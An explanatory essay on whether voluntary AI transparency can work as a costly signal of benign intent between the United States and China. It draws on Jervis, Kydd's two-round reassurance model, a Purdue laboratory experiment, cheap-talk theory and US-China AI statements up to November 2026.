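# Voluntary AI transparency as a costly signal of benign intent between rival states

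## Why rival states doubt each other's intentions about AI

Voluntary AI transparency between rival states means that one government lets another examine its AI systems, or their documents, training records or facilities, although no treaty requires it to. The government hopes to show that it plans no attack. Such a grant of access is an *opening*. The idea comes from international relations, where scholars have long argued over how a peaceful state can convince others that it is peaceful. It now also applies to the competition between the United States and China over AI.

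Transparency is needed because a government knows its own plans for AI and its rival does not. The rival sees some of what the government builds, hears what it says, and has to guess the rest.

### The security dilemma

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but states have few precautions that harmless. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain "any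 nearer to Berlin". Jervis judged Grey half right. Germany had built its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

An AI system can put two states in the same position. Suppose a government trains a system to find software flaws so that its engineers can repair the power grid and the army's networks before an intruder gets in. The same system can find those flaws in another country's networks. A rival that learns of the programme cannot tell from outside whose software the engineers are searching, so it builds a similar system to be safe. The first government, which only wanted to patch its networks, now sees a rival acquiring a tool for breaking into them, though neither government has lied or wanted a quarrel. In the abstract of his article, Jervis names two conditions that ease the dilemma: defence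 has the advantage over attack, and defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The flaw-finding system does not meet the second condition, because whether it is defensive or offensive depends entirely on how its owner uses it.

Private companies build the leading American AI systems, but this does not remove rivals' doubts about American intentions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that the US government already buys AI for military use from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, under awards with a ceiling of $200 million. They also cite research showing that Chinese military analysts, reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, treated the company's abilities as an extension of the American state's.

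Even a state that correctly reads a rival's current government must also allow for future changes, since leaders, as Jervis observed, cannot bind their successors or even their own later selves. In November 2026, Donald Trump assured Xi Jinping that their two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

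### Benign states, hostile states and trust

Theorists simplify the rival's question by supposing that a state is one of two types. A *benign* state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a rival that cooperates. A *hostile* state has the opposite preference. Cooperation here covers any restraint that leaves a state more exposed, such as capping a military AI programme or leaving the other side's networks alone. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, attached numbers to the types in order to test a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd in the laboratory:

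| | Both cooperate | It exploits a cooperating rival | Both compete | Its rival exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign state | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile state | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

A hostile state does better by competing, whatever its rival does, while a benign state does better by matching its rival. The benign state's choice therefore depends on whether it thinks its rival is benign or hostile. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes Kydd's definition of trust as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation". The models represent this belief as *t*, the probability one state assigns to the other being benign.

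In the table, a benign state's best choice depends on *t*, the probability it assigns to its rival being benign. Suppose it chooses only once and expects a benign rival to cooperate and a hostile rival to compete. If it cooperates, it gets 2 with probability *t* and −1 otherwise, an average of 3*t* − 1. If it competes, it gets 1 with probability *t* and 0 otherwise, an average of *t*. Cooperating is better only when *t* is above one half. Two benign states that each put the other's chance of being benign at 40 per cent will therefore both compete and get nothing, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

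Yoder and Haynes note that if states knew for certain whether their rivals were benign or hostile, benign states could cooperate without risk, and only hostile ones would have reason to compete. Scholars disagree about how much real states can learn about each other's intentions. Offensive realists hold that they can learn almost nothing, so a prudent government must treat every rival as hostile. Their critics answer that a benign state can act in ways that a hostile one would not. The most developed version of that answer is Kydd's model, in which two states interact first over small stakes and then over larger ones.

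### Reassurance and costly signals

*Reassurance* means acting to raise a rival's trust by convincing it that you have no wish to fight. Deterrence instead means convincing a rival that you are strong and willing to fight, so that it expects losses too heavy for an attack to make sense. The two can conflict, since the weapon that makes a threat believable also gives the rival something to fear, but they also depend on each other. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the person who stops can expect not to be shot.

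A state achieves little by saying that it is benign, because a hostile state would say so too. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker. The standard account of what works better comes from the labour market. In an example from the economist Michael Spence, an employer cannot see which applicants are able. Suppose that a diploma brings its holder 100 in extra pay, and that earning it takes effort equivalent to 60 for an able student and 140 for a less able one. Only able students will earn it, so the employer can identify them by their diplomas, even if they learned nothing useful. The lecture slides *Signaling* explicitly assume that education has no effect on productivity. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, thus explained why an employer might sensibly pay for a qualification as evidence alone.

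A *costly signal* between states is an act that a hostile state would lose too much by copying. Yoder stresses that the act need not hurt an honest sender, though he adds that the best-known reassuring acts usually do, because a state that holds back is also easier to attack. If only benign states perform the act, the outcome is *separating*, and the rival learns which type it faces. If both types perform it, or neither does, the outcome is *pooling*, and the rival learns nothing. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other when they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation.

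Voluntary transparency might signal benign intent because a hostile government would lose more from it than a benign one. A government planning a surprise attack with an AI system that finds security flaws would lose the surprise if it showed a rival which networks the system had been searching. A government that had searched only its own networks would lose less, though it would still reveal their weak points.

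### Decisive advantage and preventive attack

Rival states have mistrusted each other's weapons for centuries, but most of those weapons threatened losses from which a state could recover. Some analysts think that a country far enough ahead in AI could disable its rivals' defences, perhaps even their nuclear forces, and then dictate terms. A lead that would let a state impose its will on rivals at little risk is a *decisive advantage*, usually called a "decisive strategic advantage" in the literature. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such a lead is feasible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Their argument does not depend on feasibility, because a government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may act on that belief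 even if the advantage is technically impossible.

The payoffs above show how the belief affects trust. If a benign state loses 9 instead of 1 when its rival exploits it, and the other numbers stay the same, cooperating averages 11*t* − 9 and competing still averages *t*, so cooperating is better only when *t* is above nine tenths. The figure of 9 is arbitrary, but the worse the outcome of misplaced trust, the surer a state has to be before it cooperates. Jervis made the same point without discussing AI. A state that can survive a mistake can wait to see what its rival does, whereas an easily destroyed state has reason to strike at the first sign of danger.

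The gravest possible response is a *preventive attack*, in which a state attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger and dangerous later. According to Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, states can fight such wars if they mistrust each other enough. The danger of attack also gives a state that is pulling ahead a reason to reassure its rival. Yoder explains that a government tries to reassure a rival only if the rival could otherwise hurt it, and that a hostile government has just as much reason to avoid that harm as a benign one. Both types therefore gain from looking harmless while their rival can still catch up.

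The state leading in AI may not have to remove every doubt. Patell and Guest write that a rival would be unsure whether AI can yield a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on course for one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. A modest rise in trust might be enough to keep such a rival from war, since war with a nuclear power is itself a terrible choice.

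### What a state could open

A government that decided on an opening would have several things to show, and each would answer a different question.

- A *model specification* is the document in which a developer sets out how its AI system is meant to behave. From it, and from a government's own policies on AI, a rival learns what the builders say they want.
- Test results show what the system managed under examination, for instance whether it could break into a defended network. The rival has to take the tester's word for how thorough the examination was.
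- With access to a running model, a rival can set its own tasks and see which ones the system carries out and which it refuses.
- A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that, together, make up the system. A rival that holds them can run the system on its own machines and study it from the inside.
- Training records reveal which data, methods and quantities of computing power went into the system, and so may reveal whether its builders trained it for a task such as choosing targets.
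- At a data centre a rival could learn how much computing power the state has. The catalogue *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes counting the chips by their identifiers, looking for tampering, auditing security, and comparing the site's power draw with what the declared chips should need, which would help to expose undeclared ones.
- A briefing or visit on military uses could show which commands rely on the system, for what, and at which point an officer has to approve its output. This comes closest to what the rival fears.

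Even a generous selection from this list would leave gaps. A system that refuses to help with an attack today may not refuse tomorrow. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo the training behind such refusals, and the owner always holds them. The rival would also want to know that no other powerful system is hidden elsewhere. Patell and Guest suggest that to establish this, it might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

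Treaty inspection could serve the same purpose as voluntary transparency. Under a treaty, both sides agree in advance what inspectors may see, and a state that turns them away breaks its word. In a voluntary opening, the government chooses what to show and when to stop, so its rival learns less from any single visit, but the rival can also learn something from the government's decision to let it in without being forced to. Treaty inspection looked unlikely in late 2026. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His objection would not stop either government from voluntarily opening some of its AI work to the other.

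News coverage of the US-China talks up to December 2026 contains no report that either government had let the other's inspectors examine a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable of its day. The nearest step concerned testing methods, which a government can explain without giving anyone access to its models. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. The coverage could have missed a quiet arrangement, or one between other states. Developers who publish their models' weights give foreign governments something to study, but those weights are available to everyone, and the developers' unreleased models stay private.

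## Kydd's model of how mistrustful states reassure each other

Two states may both want to cooperate but trust each other too little to risk it. Andrew Kydd argued that they can build trust by cooperating first on something small. If a state cooperates when a hostile state would have been tempted to cheat, its rival gains some evidence that it is not hostile, and the two can move on to matters where misplaced trust would do more harm. Kydd formalized the argument in 2000, applying it to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions, and returned to it in chapter seven of *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Yoder and Haynes restated the model with simple payoffs, so that readers can check each step, and then paid people to play it.

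### Two rounds and two kinds of state

In the model, two states meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or compete. Two benign states face what game theorists call a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them could leave and catch a hare. Each cell below gives the payoff of the state on the left first and its rival's second.

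| Both benign | Rival cooperates | Rival competes |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| State competes | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both states cooperate, neither wants to switch to competing, because its payoff would fall from 2 to 1. If both compete, neither wants to be the only one to cooperate, because its payoff would fall from 0 to −1. Both outcomes can therefore last, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects of the other.

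Two hostile states are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual competition.

| Both hostile | Rival cooperates | Rival competes |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| State competes | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

When a benign state meets a hostile one, each keeps its own payoffs, and if they meet just once, the only stable outcome is that both compete.

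A benign state does not know whether it is in a stag hunt or facing a hostile rival, and its trust, *t*, is the probability it assigns to the stag hunt. Its rival is uncertain about it too, so even a benign state that trusts its rival may compete if it expects the rival to distrust it and compete in self-defence. Yoder and Haynes give both states the same starting trust for convenience, and note that Kydd found this made no difference to his substantive results.

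The two rounds need not matter equally. Yoder and Haynes multiply every first-round payoff by a number, α, and leave the second-round payoffs unchanged. If α is 0.5, two benign states that cooperate in both rounds get 1 each in the first and 2 each in the second. Only the ratio of the two rounds' weights matters, so giving the first round a weight of 1/3 and the second 2/3 would describe the same game. Values of α from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers weight the rounds in the same way.

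After the first round, each state sees what the other did and revises its trust. The second round is the last, so a hostile state has no reason to preserve its rival's trust and competes. A benign state cooperates in the second round only if its trust is now above one half. The first round matters because it can lift a rival's trust above that threshold.

### Four outcomes

What the states do depends on how much they trust each other at the start and on how much the first round matters.

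When trust is above one half and the first round matters little, both benign and hostile states cooperate in that round, which is called cooperative pooling. Hostile states cooperate because competing would give them away, and they would lose the chance to exploit a trusting rival later, when more is at stake. Benign states learn nothing from the first round, but they trusted their rivals enough to begin with, so they cooperate in the second round and hostile states exploit them.

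When trust is low and the first round matters a great deal, benign and hostile states alike compete in both rounds. A benign state would like to show that it is benign, but doing so would leave it too vulnerable if its rival were hostile. This outcome, competitive pooling, is the world that offensive realists describe.

When trust is low and the first round matters very little, the outcome is mixed, and hostile states cooperate in the first round only some of the time. Suppose 20 of a hundred states are benign. If all 80 hostile states cooperated in the first round, a cooperating state would still have only a one-in-five chance of being benign. No benign state would then cooperate in the second round, so the hostile states would have gained nothing by cooperating in the first. At most 20 of the 80 can copy the benign states before a cooperating state becomes more likely hostile than benign.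 Benign states also answer first-round cooperation with cooperation only some of the time.

Kydd's argument depends on the outcome between these two low-trust cases. If the first round matters enough, but not too much, benign states cooperate in it and hostile states compete. Each state then knows the other's type, so two benign states cooperate in the second round without risk.

Universal competition is also stable in this game at every level of trust, because a state that expects its rival to compete loses by cooperating alone. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting this possibility aside. They think it unrealistic that two states that trust each other enough would settle on the worse outcome, and they add that a cooperative first move helps the states coordinate on the better one. That reasoning is more persuasive for states that have cooperated before than for those with a long habit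 of secrecy. If neither government expects the other ever to open its AI systems, each has reason to keep its own closed, and the model does not explain what would change their expectations.

### How much the first round must matter

Offensive realists doubt that a gesture can be both convincing and safe enough to make, an objection Yoder and Haynes call a "Goldilocks problem". On this view, even a benign state will find any convincing gesture too dangerous if it feels insecure. A state that feels safe can risk a gesture, but the gesture will be unconvincing because a hostile state in the same position would make it too, while waiting for a better moment to attack.

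The payoffs determine whether a middle exists. The derivation below starts from the payoffs Yoder and Haynes print, but the steps are not theirs. Suppose benign states cooperate in the first round, hostile states compete, and every state knows this. Other states will then take a state that cooperates to be benign and one that competes to be hostile. This arrangement is stable only if neither type would rather act like the other. Cooperating in the first round instead of competing changes a state's payoff in three ways.

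| Effect of cooperating in the first round | Chance | Benign state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benign rival trusts it in the second round | *t* | +2 | +2 |
| It forgoes exploiting a benign rival in the first round | *t* | +α | −α |
| A hostile rival exploits it in the first round | 1 − *t* | −α | −α |

Either type of state gains 2 from earning a benign rival's trust by cooperating in the first round. The benign state uses that trust for mutual cooperation, and the hostile state uses it to exploit the rival. If either had competed at first, the rival would have competed in return and left it with 0. The two types differ in their first-round payoffs against a benign rival. Cooperating gives the benign state 2α instead of α, but it gives the hostile state α instead of 2α. Against a hostile rival, cooperating gives both types −α instead of 0.

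Weighting each effect by its chance, a benign state gains 2*t* + *t*α − (1 − *t*)α by cooperating. It is willing to cooperate as long as this is not negative, which means that α(1 − 2*t*) must be no more than 2*t*. When *t* is below one half, that gives an upper limit:

α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

A hostile state that copies the benign one gains 2*t* − *t*α − (1 − *t*)α, which reduces to 2*t* − α. It is content to compete as long as this is not positive, which gives a lower limit:

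α ≥ 2*t*

If two states each see a one in five chance that the other is benign, benign states cooperate and hostile states compete when α is between 0.4 and 0.67. At α = 0.5, a benign state gains 0.1 on average by cooperating, while a hostile state would lose 0.1 by copying it. At α = 0.2, a hostile state would gain 0.2 by copying, so cooperation no longer identifies a benign state. At α = 1, even a benign state would lose 0.2 by cooperating, so both types compete and the rival learns nothing.

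These limits agree with the outcomes Yoder and Haynes list for their experiment. At a trust of one third, benign and hostile states should separate for α between 0.67 and 2. Yoder and Haynes expect separation at 0.8 and 1, the mixed outcome at 0.6 and below, and competition at 2, where a benign state is exactly indifferent. At a trust of one half or more, the upper limit disappears because even a single meeting would be worth the risk. Hostile states still copy benign ones until α reaches 1 at a trust of one half, and 1.33 at a trust of two thirds.

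The workable range, in which the benign state cooperates and the hostile state does not, never closes entirely, however low trust falls. The benign state gains 2*t*α more from cooperating than the hostile state does, and this difference is positive whenever there is any trust. As the first round matters more, cooperation becomes unattractive to both types, but always to the hostile type first.

That same quantity explains why the range narrows. The two types differ only in how they would treat a cooperating rival, and a state with little trust expects few rivals to cooperate. When each state expects nine rivals in ten to be hostile, benign and hostile states make almost the same calculation, since both mainly worry about being exploited.

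| Trust, *t* | Smallest workable α | Largest workable α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

This narrowing does no harm in the model, where both states know α exactly, but real governments do not have that knowledge. At a trust of 0.1, the largest workable stake is only a quarter larger than the smallest, and no foreign ministry can judge the importance of a concession that finely. A government that aims for the middle of that range may offer something so small that its rival dismisses it, or face a demand so large that it refuses.

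States must also be free to choose how much they put at risk. If the first step has to matter exactly as much as what comes after (α = 1), the types separate only when trust is between a quarter and one half. Below a quarter, benign states compete. Kydd's conclusion that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with" (2005, quoted in Yoder and Haynes) therefore depends on the states finding a first step of the right size, which must be smaller the more they mistrust each other. Yoder and Haynes call this progress from small stakes to larger ones iterated reassurance.

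### The premise behind the result

Yoder and Haynes trace Kydd's conclusion to a single premise, that benign and hostile states both care about their security and lose equally when a rival exploits their cooperation. Only a hostile state gives up a gain by cooperating, because only it wants to exploit its rival. At any given level of fear, a benign state is therefore more willing to cooperate than a hostile one.

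In Spence's labour market model, every able student who earns a diploma spends effort to get it, whereas a benign state that cooperates in the first round of Kydd's model only risks a loss. It gains immediately if its rival is also benign and loses only if it has misjudged its rival. A benign state can therefore lose little on average by sending such a signal, even when the signal is hard for a hostile state to copy.

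The printed payoffs make exploitation fairly mild. If a state loses 9 instead of 1 when a rival exploits it, as it might if it feared the rival would gain a decisive advantage, then at a trust of 0.2 the types separate only if α lies between 0.054 and 0.057. A workable first step still exists, but it is tiny and leaves almost no room for error.

Suppose the loss is 1 again, but exploiting a rival is worth 4 to a hostile state instead of 2. At a trust of 0.1, a hostile state will copy cooperation for any α below 0.33, because it expects a larger gain in the second round. A benign state will cooperate only up to 0.25, so no stake separates the two. At a trust of 0.2, only stakes between 0.57 and 0.67 separate them. A workable first step is therefore guaranteed at every level of trust only if the gain a hostile state expects from later betrayal is not much greater than the benefit a benign state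 expects from later cooperation. The printed payoffs happen to meet this condition. It fits the one Kydd attached to his result in 2000, that trustworthy states must be more willing to take risks, since a large enough later gain may make the hostile state the more willing one.

### The model in the laboratory

The model describes what perfectly rational states would do. To see what people do, Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, play the game at Purdue University. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions of 24 to 43 plays each.

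For every play, the experimenters paired the participants at random and made each one benign or hostile, with the chance of being benign set at one third, one half or two thirds. Players knew their own type and the odds for their partner's. The importance of the first round, α, also varied at random among six values from 0.2 to 2. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for competing alone, 33 cents for mutual competition and nothing if exploited. A hostile player earned 67 cents for mutual cooperation and $1 for competing alone, and the other amounts were the same. These are the payoffs from the tables above, rescaled so that nobody could lose money.

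After the first round, each player learned what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess. Players also stated their confidence in the guess, from 50 to 100 per cent, and then both chose again. Recording beliefs as well as choices made it possible to tell whether reassurance failed because players did not make cooperative moves or because their partners did not believe them.

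Yoder and Haynes deliberately gave the theory an easy test, reasoning that if it failed under favourable conditions, it was unlikely to do well in the far messier world of real governments. They first ran trials with only the lowest level of trust, but cooperation fell so far below the predicted level that they added two higher levels of trust. With three levels of trust and six values of α, there were 18 conditions. Under the model, benign players should have cooperated in the first round in 17 of them, and every pair of benign players should have cooperated in the second round in 14.

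Every effect went in the direction Kydd's model implies. Benign players cooperated in the first round about equally often at the three lowest values of α and less often above them. Hostile players stopped cooperating at much lower values, with a steep fall between α = 0.2 and α = 0.4. A cooperative move was therefore stronger evidence that a player was benign when it was riskier. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when α was 0.2, and nearly 85 per cent when it was 2. Players' trust in a cooperating partner also rose more when the first round mattered more. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round at the middle values of α, where cooperative moves were both fairly common and fairly believable.

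Benign pairs cooperated far less than the model predicts. With all levels of trust combined, their second-round cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 per cent, at α = 0.6. With the most trusting starting odds, it peaked at 54 per cent, at α = 1, although the model predicts that every benign pair will cooperate under those odds at every value of α. With the least trusting odds, between 60 and 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round when α was between 0.4 and 1. That range includes α = 0.8 and α = 1, where the model predicts that the types will separate and every benign pair will cooperate.

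Sensible caution might explain some of the gap, since cooperating is riskier than in the model if a player expects others to behave erratically. Yoder and Haynes therefore recalculated the best choices using the rates at which the other participants actually cooperated. Benign players still competed in 43.4 per cent of the first rounds in which cooperating had the higher expected payoff. At the highest level of trust with α = 0.6, for instance, a first-round cooperator could expect to earn 91 cents and a competitor 65.

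Beliefs partly explain why some benign players competed in the first round when they should not have. Yoder and Haynes compared these players with benign players who cooperated. After seeing a partner cooperate, the cooperators raised their trust by 0.254 on average, but the competitors raised theirs by only 0.189. The competitors also judged their partners less accurately, with 65 per cent of their guesses correct against 79 per cent for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes allow that fear of losing may also have contributed, but it does not by itself explain the difference in accuracy. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation because players did not change their behaviour much over a session.

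Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do but may be right about how some decision makers behave. On their reading, only some people are disposed to worst-case thinking. The effect of a sound signal therefore depends partly on who in the rival government interprets it.

*Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, provides similar evidence. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of another state's army as a believable sign of hostility, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. The respondents were not the officials who would assess a rival's AI programme, and they had no financial stake in being right. But if officials share this bias, each step back from confrontation would count for less than the step towards it that came before.

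Initial trust also mattered more than Kydd's emphatic statement suggests. Benign players cooperated less often on the first move when their partner was less likely to be benign, and benign pairs cooperated significantly more in the second round at the highest level of trust than at the other two. Yoder and Haynes do not think this undermines the model's logic, because the range of workable stakes narrows as trust falls. But it suggests that two deeply suspicious states will find it harder to reassure each other than two mildly suspicious ones.

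It is uncertain how well students represent policymakers. If experienced officials reason more carefully, the model may describe them better than it described the players at Purdue. Yoder and Haynes accept this, but they argue that those who are optimistic about reassurance now have to show that policymakers would do better. Signalling was also easier in the laboratory than in international politics in some respects. The players knew the odds, the payoffs and the value of α, and they saw at once whether their partner had cooperated. A government watching a rival's AI programme knows none of this for certain. But governments know far more about each other than randomly paired strangers do, and unlike the players, they can talk before they act.

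### What an opening of AI systems must have in common with the first move

Cooperating in the first round of Kydd's model exposes a state to a rival that may abuse its restraint, and means giving up a gain that only a hostile state would want. Opening up AI systems has to do both to work in the same way.

Disclosing the system that finds security flaws shows a rival where the government's own networks are weak, which harms a benign government as much as a hostile one. Disclosure also gives up the advantage of surprise in a planned attack, which only a hostile government has to lose.

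Transparency can distinguish a benign government from a hostile one only if it involves a loss of surprise. If a government reveals only the weak points of its own power grid, it is equally exposed whether it is benign or hostile. Whatever makes the disclosure worthwhile for one type also makes it worthwhile for the other, so changing the stakes cannot separate them.

Exposure matters because it lets a smaller opening persuade, which helps states that dare not begin with a large one. In the game with a trust of 0.2, four fifths of a hostile state's expected loss from copying cooperation comes from the danger that its rival will exploit it, and one fifth from giving up the chance to exploit its rival. If an opening left the sender entirely safe, only that forgone gain would deter a hostile state. In this game, α would then have to be at least 2, meaning the first step would have to matter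 at least twice as much as everything that followed.

A government that opens its systems first and alone is also slightly worse off than a state in Kydd's game, where a benign rival cooperates in the same round and both gain immediately. If a benign government gets no immediate return from opening its systems, even from a benign rival, but can see whether the rival abuses what it has learned, the workable range at a trust of 0.2 narrows from 0.4 to 0.67, when both states move together, to 0.4 to 0.5.

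## Why declarations and other cheap gestures persuade little

A government can safely offer a suspicious rival a declaration because it exposes no AI system. Even a government afraid to take the kind of small first step Kydd described can sign one, but a hostile government can sign one just as safely.

### Why a hostile state signs too

Benign and hostile states gain equally from being trusted. Yoder and Haynes assign a benign rival's trust a payoff of 2 for both types of state.

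Benign and hostile states will both make a declaration that costs nothing. Adding a cost does not help if it is the same for both. Suppose that signing costs any government 0.3, perhaps through a quarrel with its own generals, and that a fifth of rivals are benign and would believe the signature. The signature is then worth 0.4 on average to either type, so both sign. At a cost of 0.5, neither does. The two types can act differently only if signing costs the hostile state more.

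Hostile states have no reason to refuse to sign a declaration if they lose nothing by signing. If both hostile and benign states sign, the signature does not change a rival's beliefs about the signer's intent. A government that means to use an AI system against its rival can also publish a model specification full of peaceful rules, and it loses almost nothing by doing so unless the rival can compare the rules with the system.

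### When both states are benign and talk still fails

In the cases so far, the rival doubts the sender's motives. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, asked whether talk would help two states that do not doubt each other's motives but are unsure whether military technology favours the attacker or the defender. They had in mind the uncertainty before the First World War, which resembles the present uncertainty about AI.

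Suppose each government scores how far AI favours defence. A negative score means attacking first is so advantageous that even a state concerned only with its safety does best by competing. A positive score means two such states are in a stag hunt and would both gain by cooperating. Each side's analysts make small errors, so each government thinks its rival's score is as likely to be below its own as above it.

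Suppose there is some lowest score at which a government would cooperate. A government with exactly that score sees an even chance that its rival's score is lower, in which case the rival competes, so it can be at most 50 per cent sure that the rival will cooperate. If it needs to be surer than that, it competes, which contradicts the assumption that it would cooperate at that score. The same reasoning applies to any such score, so both governments compete even when both can see that defence has a clear advantage. Making the errors smaller does not change this result as long as some error remains.

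If a government would lose more by cooperating with a competitor than it would gain by cooperating with a cooperator, it needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival is a cooperator before it cooperates. In Yoder and Haynes's payoffs the two amounts are equal, so the threshold is exactly 50 per cent and the result narrowly fails to apply. If the loss is 9, the figure used earlier for a rival's decisive advantage, the government needs to be 90 per cent sure, which is well above 50 per cent, so the result applies.

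The two governments could announce their scores before they act. But Acharya and Ramsay assume that a state which is about to compete still prefers its rival to cooperate. A government whose score is slightly too low for cooperation will therefore send the same message as a cooperative government, and its rival has to allow for that. They proved that talk achieves nothing when the states may exchange any messages, when only one side speaks and chooses from a finite list, and when both sides speak but each has only two possible messages. The proof for two messages requires the loss from misplaced cooperation to be more than seven times the gain from matching a cooperator, a condition that a loss of 9 also meets.

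Acharya and Ramsay do not claim a general result, and they leave open whether some richer conversation could work. The governments in their model reason through an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Real governments don't do this, and Acharya and Ramsay present the chain as a metaphor for leaders' fears about how others see them. Still, the model bears on what Washington and Beijing have discussed. If better testing only made each side's estimate of AI more accurate, the two states in this model would still not cooperate. Acharya and Ramsay suspect that costly signals would work in many situations where talk does not.

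### Statements on AI from 2023 to November 2026

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states later endorsed but China did not. The declaration is not legally binding and includes no inspections. States that endorse it are expected to review AI weapons for legality, test them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A state planning an attack would want most of this anyway, because an unreliable weapon endangers its owner, so it would have lost nothing by endorsing the text. China's absence is also weak evidence of its intent, since Beijing had reasons to stay out of an American initiative whatever its plans.

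In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a hostile leader is no keener than a benign one to let a machine start a nuclear war. The commitment would have required a sacrifice only from a state that wanted automatic launch, for instance to guarantee retaliation after an attack had killed its leaders. Such a state could have agreed in Lima and built the system in secret. The United States had already made human control its policy in 2022.

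US-China AI talks under Donald Trump began with the threat from non-state groups. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported from the May summit in Beijing that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep such groups from exploiting the strongest models. A state that intends to harm its rival can also fear terrorists, so joining the protocol is no sacrifice for it.

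In September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington on a regular dialogue about "super intelligence", the American administration's name for AI, and on a channel for reporting incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) added that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A hostile government that can choose what to report loses nothing by joining, and it might gain a way to pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident. In a real accident, though, hostile and benign governments would both want the channel to work, since neither wants a war it did not choose.

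Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange testing practices. This would reveal slightly more about a hostile state than signing a declaration would, because the way a government tests its models gives some idea of what it wants from them. But each side would decide which practices to describe. Bessent did not present the talks as proof of goodwill. The Straits Times reported that he said in the same speech that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide.

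### The Shenzhen summit and the chip rule

The firmest-sounding commitment came out of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, but it became public only through a television interview the next day. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he said both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This second promise would allow an officer to approve an offensive once and then leave an AI system to choose ten thousand targets, which the first would forbid.

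The Chinese account was vaguer. Global Times (2026), relying on the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It did not mention military decisions. Xi's phrase could refer to commanders keeping control of weapons, or equally to preventing an AI system from escaping its makers' control. The following week, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Both governments may have described the conversation accurately, but without a text neither can show that the other has broken its word.

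Even Bessent's stricter wording would have required little of a hostile state. It would need a person in the chain of command, but outsiders could not see how much that person decided. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that unless states define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends. Meanwhile, the United States was preparing to rely more on machines. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, recalled that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The new command need not contradict the pledge, but unlike the pledge, it is visible and will cost money.

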